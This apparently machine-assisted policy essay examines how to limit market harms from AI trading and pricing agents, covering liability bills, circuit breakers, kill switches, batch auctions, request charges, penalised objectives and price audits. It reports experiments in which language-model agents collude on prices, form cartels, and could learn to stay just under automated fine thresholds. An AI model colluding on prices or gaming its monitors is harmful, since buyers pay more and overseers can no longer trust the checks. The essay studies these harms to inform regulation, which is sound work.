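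The bill's reach would depend heavily on the word "unintended". If a vending-machine agent proposes a cartel when its owner asked only for profit, that might well count as unintended. But an agent that keeps a price at £8 is doing what its deployer wanted, even if nobody planned the effect on buyers. The bill is also aimed at frontier AI, so it would probably not cover a small supplier whose pricing software learns by trial and error.

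Two other proposals would change developers' liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A Senate draft would give AI firms a duty of care, which suggests a negligence rule, and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of these proposals is law. They focus on developers, although the deployer chooses the goal and takes the profit in most market harms.

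### Too much liability, and the wrong person

Liability can discourage useful agents as well as harmful ones. Suppose an agent earns its deployer £1, benefits other traders by £3 because it keeps prices accurate, and costs someone else £2. Society gains £2 overall. If the deployer must pay for the harm but cannot charge for the benefit, it loses £1 and switches the agent off. This objection to liability is serious in financial markets, because language models traded more accurately than people in some experiments.

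Mistakes by courts make the problem worse. Suppose sellers who collude still have a 20% chance of paying the £12,000 penalty, while sellers who compete have a 5% chance of paying it by mistake. Honest sellers then expect to lose £600 a day, and may give up pricing software that would have saved them £500. The mistakes also weaken the deterrent, because colluding adds only £1,800 to the expected penalty instead of £2,400. Raising the penalty to £16,000 would restore the £2,400, but honest sellers would then expect to lose £800 a day. Large multipliers are therefore safest for conduct that courts can identify reliably, such as an explicit agreement to fix prices.

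Another objection to personal liability is that a supervisor may take the blame for an agent they could not control. A reasonable-steps test offers some protection, because it does not penalize supervisors for omitting steps that were not available to them. Hall replies that the manager could have chosen a simpler model. That is fair to the executive who approved the system, but much less fair to an employee who inherited it and has to monitor its alerts.

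The answer also concerns one firm's model. Mills reports that no firm asked for a change in the accountability model, but warns of harms across firms that no single firm can see. The manager responsible for one of the ten agents that pushed the share price down to £9 would have seen an ordinary sale that moved the price by 10p, and a simpler model might have made the same sale.

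## Market rules that limit or price the harm

If ten firms' agents push a share from £10 to £9, each firm could tell a court that its own sale made no difference. An exchange can automatically stop trading in the share at £9.50 for all ten firms at once, without having to prove that any of them was careless or wait for a supervisor whose job is to protect one firm's profit.

Market rules can change how fast agents act, how large their orders and purchases are, how much they pay for what they do, or what access they have to the market. The rules apply to harmless agents as well as harmful ones, so every rule has a downside even when it works.

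### Circuit breakers

In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close halts the whole share market for 15 minutes. A 13% fall triggers a second halt and a 20% fall ends trading for the day, as MIT Sloan explains. After the 2010 flash crash, regulators added a pause for individual securities. *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* (Gerig and Murphy, 2016) explains that the exchanges draw a band around the average price of the last five minutes, usually 5% either side for large companies. If the best offer to buy or sell stays at the edge of the band for more than 15 seconds, trading stops for at least five minutes.

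A trading pause should help when agents are reacting to one another's sales, because it gives other buyers time to arrive. This is hard to test because exchanges pause only shares that are already volatile. Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, avoided this problem by studying Tokyo, where the exchange sets its thresholds in yen. A limit of ¥30, for example, is 3% of a ¥1,000 share but only 2% of a ¥1,500 share, so trading in the second is more likely to pause, for a reason unrelated to the share's prospects.

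A study of the 500 most valuable firms from 2014 to 2021 found that trading pauses reduced later volatility and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Traders used the pauses to send orders against the price move. But the benefit was smaller for volatile shares that had been falling, especially when the whole market was down, which are the conditions in which a crash among similar agents would occur. Most of the pauses also came at the morning opening rather than in the middle of trading.

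Studies elsewhere are less favourable to trading halts. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) examined halts on European venues in 2016 and found lower volatility afterwards but a wider gap between buying and selling prices. *How effective are trading pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) found that American pauses helped traders find the right price during the break but made the market more volatile and less liquid afterwards. The study compared pauses with similar price moves before the rule existed, so other changes in the market may explain part of the difference.

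Much depends on how trading restarts. Germany's Xetra exchange holds a short auction instead of stopping completely. In *Price Discovery in European Volatility Interruptions*, Zimmermann (2014) studied about 1,800 of these auctions and found that they resolved an average of 36% of the uncertainty about the price.

US markets struggled to restart trading after pauses on 24 August 2015, following a worldwide sell-off. Trading stopped 1,278 times in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds whose shares trade like a company's, according to The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility*. That is an average of almost four stops each. The NYSE Arca exchange limited how far the price could move in the auction that ended each pause, which left many orders unfilled. If a fund worth $10 has fallen to $6 and each auction can raise its price by at most 10%, it needs six auctions to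 recover, which takes half an hour with five-minute pauses. Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible for August ETF Rout, SEC Says* reported that the narrow limits may have caused further delays.

Gerig and Murphy traced the fall to a surge in trading and a withdrawal of standing offers. The pauses did not start it. American exchanges later proposed replacing the auction limits, according to *Call Auction Volatility Extensions*.

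The threshold that triggers a trading halt can also attract the price. If trading halts when the market is down 7%, an investor who may need cash that afternoon has a reason to sell at 6.5%, to avoid being stuck with shares. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this "magnet effect" and reports that, as expected, the volatility of S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 rose faster and faster as the market approached the threshold. But markets come close to a threshold only on days of very bad news, so it is hard to say how much of the rise the threshold caused.

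China's experience supports this. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt at 5%, which stopped trading on two of its first four days and was quickly abolished by the authorities. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts delayed price discovery and added to volatility. Chen told MIT Sloan that thresholds should be wider in markets that normally move more, and that exchanges should look for signs of disorder as well as a falling price. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that, in theory, a halt based on volatility instead of the price level weakens the pull.

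### Order limits and kill switches

Market-wide pauses may also be too slow for software. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, where one false headline made hundreds of language-model agents sell everything, the American pause for individual shares did not start in any of 300 runs. Its 15-second wait may be the reason, since all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Two other controls prevented the crash, one that froze orders without waiting for the language model to respond and one that set a fixed loss limit outside the model.

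Financial regulators already require some limits on trading. The US Market Access Rule, which took effect in 2011, makes brokers block orders before they reach an exchange if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or look like mistakes. European Union rules in force since 2018 require firms to test their trading algorithms, cap the size of orders and have a kill switch that cancels all outstanding orders at once.

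Such limits can contain one firm's error if the firm connects them to its trading system. Citigroup's limits blocked $255 billion of the $444 billion in mistaken orders before selling began, but let the rest through. Knight Capital still had not connected its position limit a year after the American rule took effect. Agents built on language models may have the same gap. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents, and none described a way to halt trading that bypassed the model. Seven had published code, and none of it enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. Commercial agents may be better protected because their orders still pass through a broker's checks. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey in which 72% of American banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting their failures.

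Firms' own limits do less damage in a crash if they do not all take effect at once. Suppose ten funds each sell when a measure of market volatility reaches 25, and each sale raises the measure by 0.5. When it reaches 25, all ten sell and volatility rises to 30. If the funds' triggers are 25, 26, 27 and so on up to 34, the first sale raises volatility to only 25.5 and no other fund sells.

In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) tested this idea in a simulation of AI agents managing money for many clients. The simulation varied the agents' risk settings, spread their sales over several days, and added a circuit breaker triggered by their combined trading. Together, these measures made the worst five-day falls caused by the agents 63% smaller, at no measurable cost to clients. Varying the risk settings helped most with rules that sell when volatility rises, and spreading out sales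 helped most with rules that sell after losses.

Spreading clients across more AI suppliers made almost no difference to market-wide falls. Assessments the language models had in common mostly moved money between shares, whereas the automatic risk rules moved it out of shares altogether. This result comes from a single model of the market, but it suggests that regulators should ask about agents' selling rules as well as which language model they use.

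Limits on borrowing, which an editorial in Advisor Perspectives recommends, would also reduce forced sales. The fund that owed £7,800 against 1,000 shares had to sell once the price dropped below £9.75. If it had owed £6,000, it would not have had to sell until the price dropped below £7.50. But it would have had less to invest in good years.

### Guardrails for faulty models

In her June speech, Breeden said the Bank of England's work on simulating trading agents could also explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" to limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She raised this as a research question and did not propose a rule.

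A guardrail triggered only by faulty agents would miss harm from agents that work as designed. In November, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that agents could strain markets even when each one is working as intended, according to Business Quarter. In the 2010 flash crash, most of the programs involved did what their owners had built them to do, so such a guardrail would not have stopped them.

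A kill switch for one widely used model would also need a way to tell which orders came from it. European firms already have to record which algorithm made each trading decision, but the record doesn't have to name the language model behind the algorithm. If a third of the market's buyers used that model, switching it off in a crash would remove them when sellers most needed them. A more gradual response may be safer. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes starting with higher transaction costs or rate limits for the most active agents, and pausing all non-essential activity only if that fails.

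### Batch auctions and speed bumps

Stock exchanges normally fill orders one at a time in the order they arrive, so a trader who is a millionth of a second faster can take all the profit from an opportunity. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, which collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then fill them all at a single price.

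Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at £10.01 when news raises their value to £10.05. With continuous trading, the fastest trader buys them all and makes 4p a share, or £40. In a batch auction, several traders have time to respond:

| Order | Shares | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Market maker sells | 1,000 | £10.01 or more |
| Trader A buys | 1,000 | £10.04 or less |
| Trader B buys | 1,000 | £10.04 or less |
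| Trader C buys | 1,000 | £10.03 or less |

At £10.03, the three traders want 3,000 shares and only 1,000 are for sale. At £10.05, nobody wants any. The auction therefore sets the price at £10.04 and gives A and B 500 shares each, so A gains nothing by arriving before B. They make £5 each, and the market maker loses £10 instead of £40.

The market maker will usually avoid even that loss by cancelling its offer before the auction. If the traders receive news a ten-thousandth of a second before the market maker, they benefit only when it arrives in the last thousandth of the interval between auctions. Market makers who lose less to faster traders can offer everyone else better prices.

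Budish and his colleagues supported the proposal with data on two investments that follow the S&P 500. Between 2005 and 2011, competition cut the typical time in which a trader could profit from a gap between their prices from 97 to 7 milliseconds, but the profit per gap hardly changed. The estimate by Aquilina and colleagues that ending the races would cut the cost of liquidity by 17% is also encouraging, but it was calculated from races on a continuous market, not from a test of batch auctions.

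Direct tests of batch auctions are scarce. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. Exchanges have little reason to be the first to adopt batch auctions, because they may lose business to rivals that trade immediately and because they earn money by selling fast connections.

A smaller change is a speed bump, which delays incoming orders. The American exchange IEX delays them by 350 millionths of a second. In 2015 Toronto's Alpha exchange introduced a delay of one to three thousandths of a second for orders that would trade immediately, but exempted some orders posted by market makers. One study found that this raised trading costs across the Canadian market, but a Bank of Canada study found no such effect.

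Some better evidence comes from bad weather, because the fastest traders send data between Chicago and New York by microwave, which rain and snow disrupt. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found that trading costs fell during these disruptions. This supports the argument for removing speed advantages, but it does not show that a particular speed bump would remove them.

### Limits on how often prices may change

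Speed also matters in shops. In the earlier example, the slow shop charged £6.29 and the fast one £6.07, because the slow shop knew its rival would respond within the hour. If both had to set prices at the same moment and keep them for a week, each would charge the competitive £6. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay suggested such rules for that reason.

Such rules would do much less about sellers who keep prices high because they expect retaliation. When two firms sell an identical product, each keeps its price high unless it can undercut the other unanswered for so long that later profits are worth less than half as much as present ones. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that would take about seven years, so delaying the rival's response by a day changes almost nothing.

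The field evidence comes from fuel retailing. In 2009 Austria limited petrol stations to one price increase a day, and in 2011 it fixed the time of that increase at noon. Stations could still cut prices at any time. Ralf Dewenter and Ulrich Heimeshoff compared Austria with other European countries in an early study and found that the rule had lowered prices. Martin Obradovits showed in a theoretical model that it could also raise them. A station that sets its price too low cannot raise it until the next day, so it has a reason to start high, and its rivals can still match any cut at once.

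Germany adopted its own noon rule in 2026. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes how war in the Middle East was pushing up energy prices that year, so a simple comparison of prices before and after the rule would be unreliable.

Publishing fuel prices helps drivers find cheap fuel but also helps stations coordinate, and a regulator cannot easily have one effect without the other. Since 2001, stations in Western Australia have had to announce the next day's price and keep it for 24 hours, and the government publishes the prices. David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found that from about 2010, stations in Perth gradually learned to raise prices on the same day of the week, following BP's lead, and their margins rose. People probably set most of those prices, but AI agents could use the same timetable and public data.

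### Marketplaces that steer buyers to cheaper sellers

An online marketplace can make undercutting more profitable by giving cheaper sellers a better position on the page. Suppose the two shops from the first section sell through a marketplace and both charge £8, earning £36 a day. Without this steering, a shop that cuts its price does best at £6.50, where it earns £40.50. If the marketplace sends three extra customers a day to whichever shop is cheaper, a shop can cut to £7.25 and earn about £55.

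The other shop could still retaliate the next day and take those customers back. Justin Johnson, Andrew Rhodes and Matthijs Wildenbeest (2023) therefore studied a version in which a seller that cuts its price keeps its advantage in later rounds, as long as the price stays low. In theory, this can break up collusion even among sellers with unlimited patience, whom a limit on price changes would not deter. In their tests with Q-learning programs, steering could also lower prices, but favouring the cheapest seller was less reliable than a rule that took past prices into account.

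Steering may lead buyers to overlook a more expensive product that suits them better. The marketplace also may not want the lowest price. In the market where buyers want 100 − P units and each unit costs sellers £20, a 10% commission brings in £240 a day at a price of £60, £250 at £50 and £160 at £20. Commission is highest at £50, so the marketplace loses money if it steers the price any lower. A seller can also evade the rule by moving to a marketplace that does not steer.

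### Charges, quotas and purchase limits

The operator of the booking site from earlier can reduce congestion by charging for requests or limiting them. Suppose two deployers' agents use the site. Sending n thousand requests a day earns the first deployer 12n − n² pounds and the second 8n − n² pounds. Each thousand requests costs other users £4. The operator does not know what the requests are worth to either deployer.

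| Rule | First agent | Second agent | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 6,000 | 4,000 | £12 |
| Quota of 3,000 each | 3,000 | 3,000 | £18 |
| Charge of £4 per thousand | 4,000 | 2,000 | £20 |

The charge and the quota both reduce the total to 6,000 requests, but the charge does better because it leaves more of them to the deployer that values them more. The site could achieve the same result by letting the deployers trade their quotas. The first deployer would pay up to £5 for another thousand requests, and the second would sell them for anything above £3.

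A quota is safer than a charge when a little too much use does sudden, serious damage. Suppose the site crashes if it receives more than 6,000 requests a day, and the first deployer's profit is really 16n − n². At a charge of £4, its agent alone would send 6,000 requests and the two agents together would send 8,000, so the site would crash. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman set out the general rule that a charge is better when the harm from each extra unit is fairly steady, and a quota is better when that harm rises steeply.

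Base's minimum gas price, described earlier, is the best evidence that charges discourage bots. Charges can also drive away useful activity. In 2012 Canada's market regulator began charging brokers based on how many messages they sent to exchanges. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that messages fell by about 30%, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened by about 9%, because market makers need to update their offers often.

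Websites can charge or limit an agent only if they can recognise it. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, began testing a system in July 2025 that lets sites charge AI crawlers for each page. The system depends on crawlers proving who they are, for example with a digital signature, so a bot that pretends to be a person pays nothing. Requiring every visitor to prove their identity would prevent this, but people would lose some privacy.

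Purchase limits have the same weakness, since a reseller with 50 fake accounts can buy 50 times the limit. American authorities brought their first cases under the 2016 ban on ticket bots only in January 2021. A ballot removes the advantage of speed, as a batch auction does. If a ticket seller accepts applications for a day and then draws names at random, a bot that applies in the first second has no better chance than a fan who applies that evening. But a ballot works only if the seller can detect duplicate accounts.

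### Matching the rules to the harms

| Rule | Harm | Main side effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Crashes | Slower price discovery; selling before a halt | Many field studies, with mixed results |
| Pre-trade limits and kill switches | Crashes | Lost liquidity if many firms stop together | Real cases for one firm's errors; simulations for joint selling |
| Varied triggers and slower selling | Crashes | Some firms stay exposed to losses for longer | One simulation |
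| Batch auctions | Speed race | Short delays; traders may move elsewhere | Strong theory, few direct tests |
| Speed bumps | Speed race | Possibly higher costs on other exchanges | Mixed field studies |
| Limits on price changes | High prices | Slower response to costs; easier coordination | Mixed, mostly from fuel |
| Steering to cheaper sellers | High prices | Less attention to products that suit buyers better | Theory and simulations |
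| Charges per request | Overuse | Loss of some useful activity | Moderate, from blockchains and exchanges |
| Quotas and purchase limits | Overuse | Fake accounts; poor allocation between users | Clear theory, little measurement |

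## Constraints built into the agents

A booking site can change an agent's behaviour from outside by charging £4 per thousand requests. The deployer could get the same result by subtracting the same amount from the profit the agent tries to maximise. The site would not have to recognise the agent or collect any money, and the method could also work in a market that nobody runs.

Constraints on the agents themselves come in four kinds:

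- Instructions in words tell a language-model agent what to avoid, such as colluding with rivals.
- A changed objective makes harm to other people count against profit in the agent's calculations.
- Hard limits are code outside the agent that blocks an action whatever the agent has decided.
- Diversity means that the agents in a market differ in their models, data or goals. No firm can supply it alone, because it depends on what the others use.

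### Putting a price on harm

An agent with a changed objective maximises

profit − λ × estimated external cost,

where λ (lambda) is the weight on the harm. For n thousand requests to the booking site, the objective is 12n − n² − λ × 4n, which is highest when n = 6 − 2λ.

| λ | Requests a day | Profit | Harm to other users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | £36 | £24 | £12 |
| 0.5 | 5,000 | £35 | £20 | £15 |
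| 1 | 4,000 | £32 | £16 | £16 |
| 2 | 2,000 | £20 | £8 | £12 |

A weight (λ) of 1 works best here because the agent then treats £1 of harm like £1 of lost profit. A weight of 2 makes it so cautious that the total is no better than with no constraint. λ should be below 1 if the deployer already pays for some of the harm. If the site charges the deployer £3 of the £4, only a quarter of the harm is still external, so λ should be 0.25. If the estimate captures only half the harm, λ should be 2.

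If an agent counted everything buyers lose when the price exceeds the cost of production, it would sell at cost and earn nothing towards the rent. The overcharge above the competitive benchmark is a more sensible measure. If both shops in the two-shop market charge £8, each overcharges by £2 on six units, or £12 a day. With λ = 1, that price is worth £36 − £12 = £24 to each agent, less than the £32 it would get at £6.

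An agent's effect on others is hard to estimate because the firm running it often lacks the necessary data. A shop can learn from its own sales how customers respond to its prices, but the benchmark price also depends on its rival's costs and customers. A booking agent's log shows how long its own requests took, but not how long other people waited. A trading agent cannot see how much a fund has borrowed against the shares whose price the agent is pushing down. The estimate would usually have to come from someone who sees more than one firm, such as the booking site, an exchange or a regulator.

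### A penalty that lowered prices

Garra tested such a penalty in September 2026 with two DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the simulated market that Fish and colleagues had used. Garra ran each treatment seven times with each of the two earlier instructions, P1, which stresses profitability, and P2, which mentions that lower prices lead to more sales. Each run lasted 300 periods.

The simulation subtracted the penalty from the profit figure that each agent saw, and nobody told the agents about it. Every period, the simulation reduced each firm's running total by 10%, then added 15% of the firm's latest overcharge. The penalty was this total multiplied by a probability of detection, which rose with the market's average price over the previous 25 periods and with sudden price increases. These settings amount to a λ of about 1 under steady monopoly pricing, but only 0.03 close to the benchmark.

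The design draws on a 2005 model by Joseph Harrington. In that model, a fixed fine does not change a cartel's long-run price, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. Garra also tried a written warning that a regulator was monitoring the market and might penalise sustained high prices. In a third treatment, Garra added a seller that picked prices at random near the old benchmark. The table gives average prices over the last 50 periods.

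| Treatment | P1 price | P1 runs above the benchmark | P2 price | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 7 of 7 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 6 of 7 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Penalty | 1.51 | 3 of 7 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 0 of 7 | 1.29 | 1.39 |

With P1, the warning removed a little over half of the price excess above the benchmark, and the penalty removed about 86%. With P2, prices were below the benchmark without either treatment and slightly higher under both, though with seven runs that difference may be chance.

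The penalty took an average of 4.74% of the P1 firms' gross profit, but the lower price cost them much more. Under the market's demand formula, each firm earns about 31 per period when both charge 1.73 and about 24 when both charge 1.51. A deployer that built the penalty into its own agent's objective would pay no actual penalty, but it would still earn roughly a quarter less because of the lower price.

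Garra had the exact benchmark, but a real deployer would have to estimate it. The experiment does not show how well the penalty works when that estimate is bad.

### Telling agents not to collude

A plain instruction had a far larger effect in one experiment and almost none in another. Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how. Two patient agents had been charging 57% above the competitive benchmark. After the instruction, they charged 29% below it, a price close to cost that leaves each firm with about a tenth of its competitive profit.

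Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, simulated a market with two firms and two goods, where agents collude by each leaving one good mostly to the other. They ran 90 simulations with no constraint, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the agents' instructions, and 90 with automatic warnings, fines and suspensions. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the unconstrained runs, 44% of those with the ban and 6% of those with automatic penalties. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and could reach 100%. The firms' combined profit fell by 16%, partly because of the fines.

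The fines were probably less effective than the result suggests. The system triggered them based on how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market was, and the researchers used the same two measures to assess collusion. Agents that learned to stay under the thresholds would score well even if buyers gained little.

GPT-5-mini cut its prices almost to cost in one experiment, but in the other the written ban made its collusion worse, raising its average grade from 2.93 to 3.60 on a scale of 0 to 4. A deployer therefore cannot assume that an instruction that worked in one market will work in another. Perhaps the model identifies a high price as collusion more easily than a division of products.

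### Hard limits and mixed markets

A hard limit does not depend on how a model interprets its instructions. It suits harms that grow with quantity, such as requests to a website, and the spending cap in the supply-chain experiment was a limit of this kind. Hard limits suit prices badly because the benchmark price changes with costs. In the two-shop market, the benchmark is £6 when a unit costs £2 and £7.33 when a unit costs £4, so a fixed ceiling of £6 would be too low if the unit cost rose to £4.

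Mixing different agents can break collusion, but not reliably. In Lee's experiment, only the market with one agent from each of four companies was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found about as much collusion between different models as between copies of the same one. Garra's random seller had a stronger effect, perhaps because nothing the other two sellers did could make it raise its price. Part of that effect came from extra competition, which also lowered the benchmark.

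### Auditing prices after the fact

A regulator could leave the agents unconstrained and check afterwards whether they had competed. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test that does not need the benchmark. The test measures how much more a seller could have earned if, every time it charged a particular price, it had charged a different one instead and rivals' prices had stayed the same. The average missed profit is the seller's calibrated regret, which should be very low for a seller that competes once it has learned the market.

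When both shops charge £8, either could have earned £4.50 more a day by charging £6.50, so each has a regret of £4.50. The slow shop that charges £6.29 against a fast rival has a regret of only about 14p. With a tolerance of £1 a day, the test would flag the £8 shops and pass the slow one. A ban on prices above the benchmark would have caught the slow shop. The test would also flag programs that never learned that undercutting is profitable, which a ban on retaliation would miss.

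The test requires three records for each round: the price the agent charged, the probability it gave each possible price, and how much it sold. The regulator uses these to estimate what the agent would have sold at other prices. If an agent charges £6.50 in 2% of rounds and sells nine units each time, the regulator counts 9/0.02 = 450 units for each of those rounds and zero for the rest, which averages nine units per round. The regulator needs neither the source code nor the rivals' records. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) points out that a regulator with the full code and training data could use other methods.

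The test can wrongly flag an honest seller that rarely experiments, because the data do not show what other prices would have earned. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) drops the requirement to try every price. Its version of the test passes a seller if the largest missed profit consistent with the data is small.

The amount of data required is a more serious obstacle. Suppose a seller has ten possible prices and charges each at least 1% of the time. For a margin of error of 10% of the highest price, with 95% confidence, the original formula requires about 1.7 billion rounds, each one potential sale. The formula allows for the worst case, so a less conservative test could use far fewer rounds, but its guarantee would be weaker.

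Colluding sellers can also pass an audit. The two shops' £8 price would be competitive if units cost £5 instead of £2, so a regulator who knows only that the cost is between £2 and £5 would have to pass them. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learning sellers with prices above the competitive level passed when the regulator allowed for costs far above the true ones. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that auditing one firm at a time can also miss agents whose bids move together.

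Tacit collusion is generally lawful, so legislators would have to require firms to pass the audit. Apart from its data requirements, the audit need not burden honest firms much. A seller can meet the standard whatever its rivals do, and *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that learning algorithms can satisfy it easily.

### Why a firm would drop the constraint

Even a constraint that works has to survive the deployer's interest in removing it:

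1. A constraint that protects outsiders lowers the deployer's profit.
2. A firm that is free to drop such a constraint will drop it.
3. The constraint will therefore last only if a rule requires it, a buyer demands it, or a developer builds it in for everyone.

Constraints usually reduce the deployer's profit. Limiting the booking agent to 4,000 requests costs its deployer £4 a day, and Garra's penalty would cost each firm about a quarter of its profit. But a spending cap can save the deployer money, and a constraint that forces a shop to compete raises its profit if prices are high because the rival's agent has never learned to respond to price cuts. A shop that cuts its price from £8 to £6 earns £40 a day instead of £36 for as long as its rival stays at £8, and only £32 once the rival follows.

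Some firms would keep a costly constraint out of decency or fear of a lawsuit, so it is too strong to assume that every firm would drop one. The assumption is safer for constraints that nobody can check. Keppo and colleagues doubt that firms have an incentive to add an anti-collusion instruction or that an authority could verify it. A firm could show an inspector one set of instructions and run another.

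Ordinary shoppers cannot demand constraints on an agent they never see, but a marketplace is better placed to do so. Hartline and colleagues suggest that platforms such as Airbnb and eBay may want to recommend only pricing algorithms that will not expose the platforms to price-fixing claims. This approach constrains agents only as far as doing so serves the platform's own interest.

### What developers' rules cover

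A developer can put a constraint into every copy of a model, so the deployer cannot remove it by editing a prompt. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the rules OpenAI published for its models in February 2025 required them to comply with the law and ruled out "directly taking illegal actions". These rules prohibit an agent from arranging a cartel by email, but not from keeping its price at £8 without any agreement with competitors.

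OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists preventing serious harm to users or others among the company's goals, but describes benefiting humanity as "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The company wants its models to follow instructions from OpenAI, developers and users instead. There is a good case for this, because an agent that weighed the public interest for itself would be hard to predict and harder to hold to account. But it also means a deployer's instruction to maximise profit largely decides what the agent does within the law.

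Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) goes further by calling for a model that is helpful to the people it works for "as well as to society". According to Lawfare, the constitution's values take priority over any other instructions from Anthropic or a user. Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document directly in training. Claude models released after January 2026 still formed cartels in the vending-machine simulations, although in principle no deployer can remove this constraint.

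Developers also have an incentive to avoid constraints that reduce deployers' profits. If one company's model gave up a quarter of its deployers' profit to keep prices competitive, some deployers would switch to another model. A constraint is therefore most likely to last if it costs deployers little or if the law requires it of every developer.

### Public aims and agents that act alike

The penalised objective is one possible answer to Breeden's question of whether agents' objectives could include public policy aims. A central bank can see more of the financial system than any trading firm, so it could publish the cost that a sale imposes on others. This might be nothing on a calm day and 2p a share when many borrowers are close to their limits. With a 2p penalty, an agent would wait if selling at once saved it only 1p a share, but would still sell if it saved 5p.

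In a pension fund, the savers would bear the cost of waiting. The published figure could also cause trouble, because agents that expect it to rise soon each have a reason to sell first, much as investors may sell before a trading halt.

This is one form of a wider objection, that a common constraint makes agents more alike and so more likely to make the same mistake together. Xu and colleagues measured the similarity between agents in a simulated auction, using 20 language models, each with three different sets of instructions. After allowing for the information all bidders shared, the bids of two agents built on the same model had a correlation of 0.053, while the bids of agents built on different models were almost uncorrelated. By the formula for correlated agents, the average error of 100 agents with a correlation of 0.053 has more than six times the variance it would have if they were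 independent. Different instructions did not remove the similarity between agents built on the same model, and a shared constraint might increase it.

How much this matters depends on which behavior the constraint makes uniform. Booking agents can all stop at 4,000 requests without harm, but if every trading agent stops buying at the same price, the constraint can cause the crash it was meant to prevent. Varying the thresholds between firms, as described earlier, would reduce that risk. Shared instructions carry another risk: if one backfired, as the written ban did with GPT-5-mini, it would backfire for every firm at once. The objection mostly doesn't apply to audits, because they set a standard for results and let each firm choose its own program.
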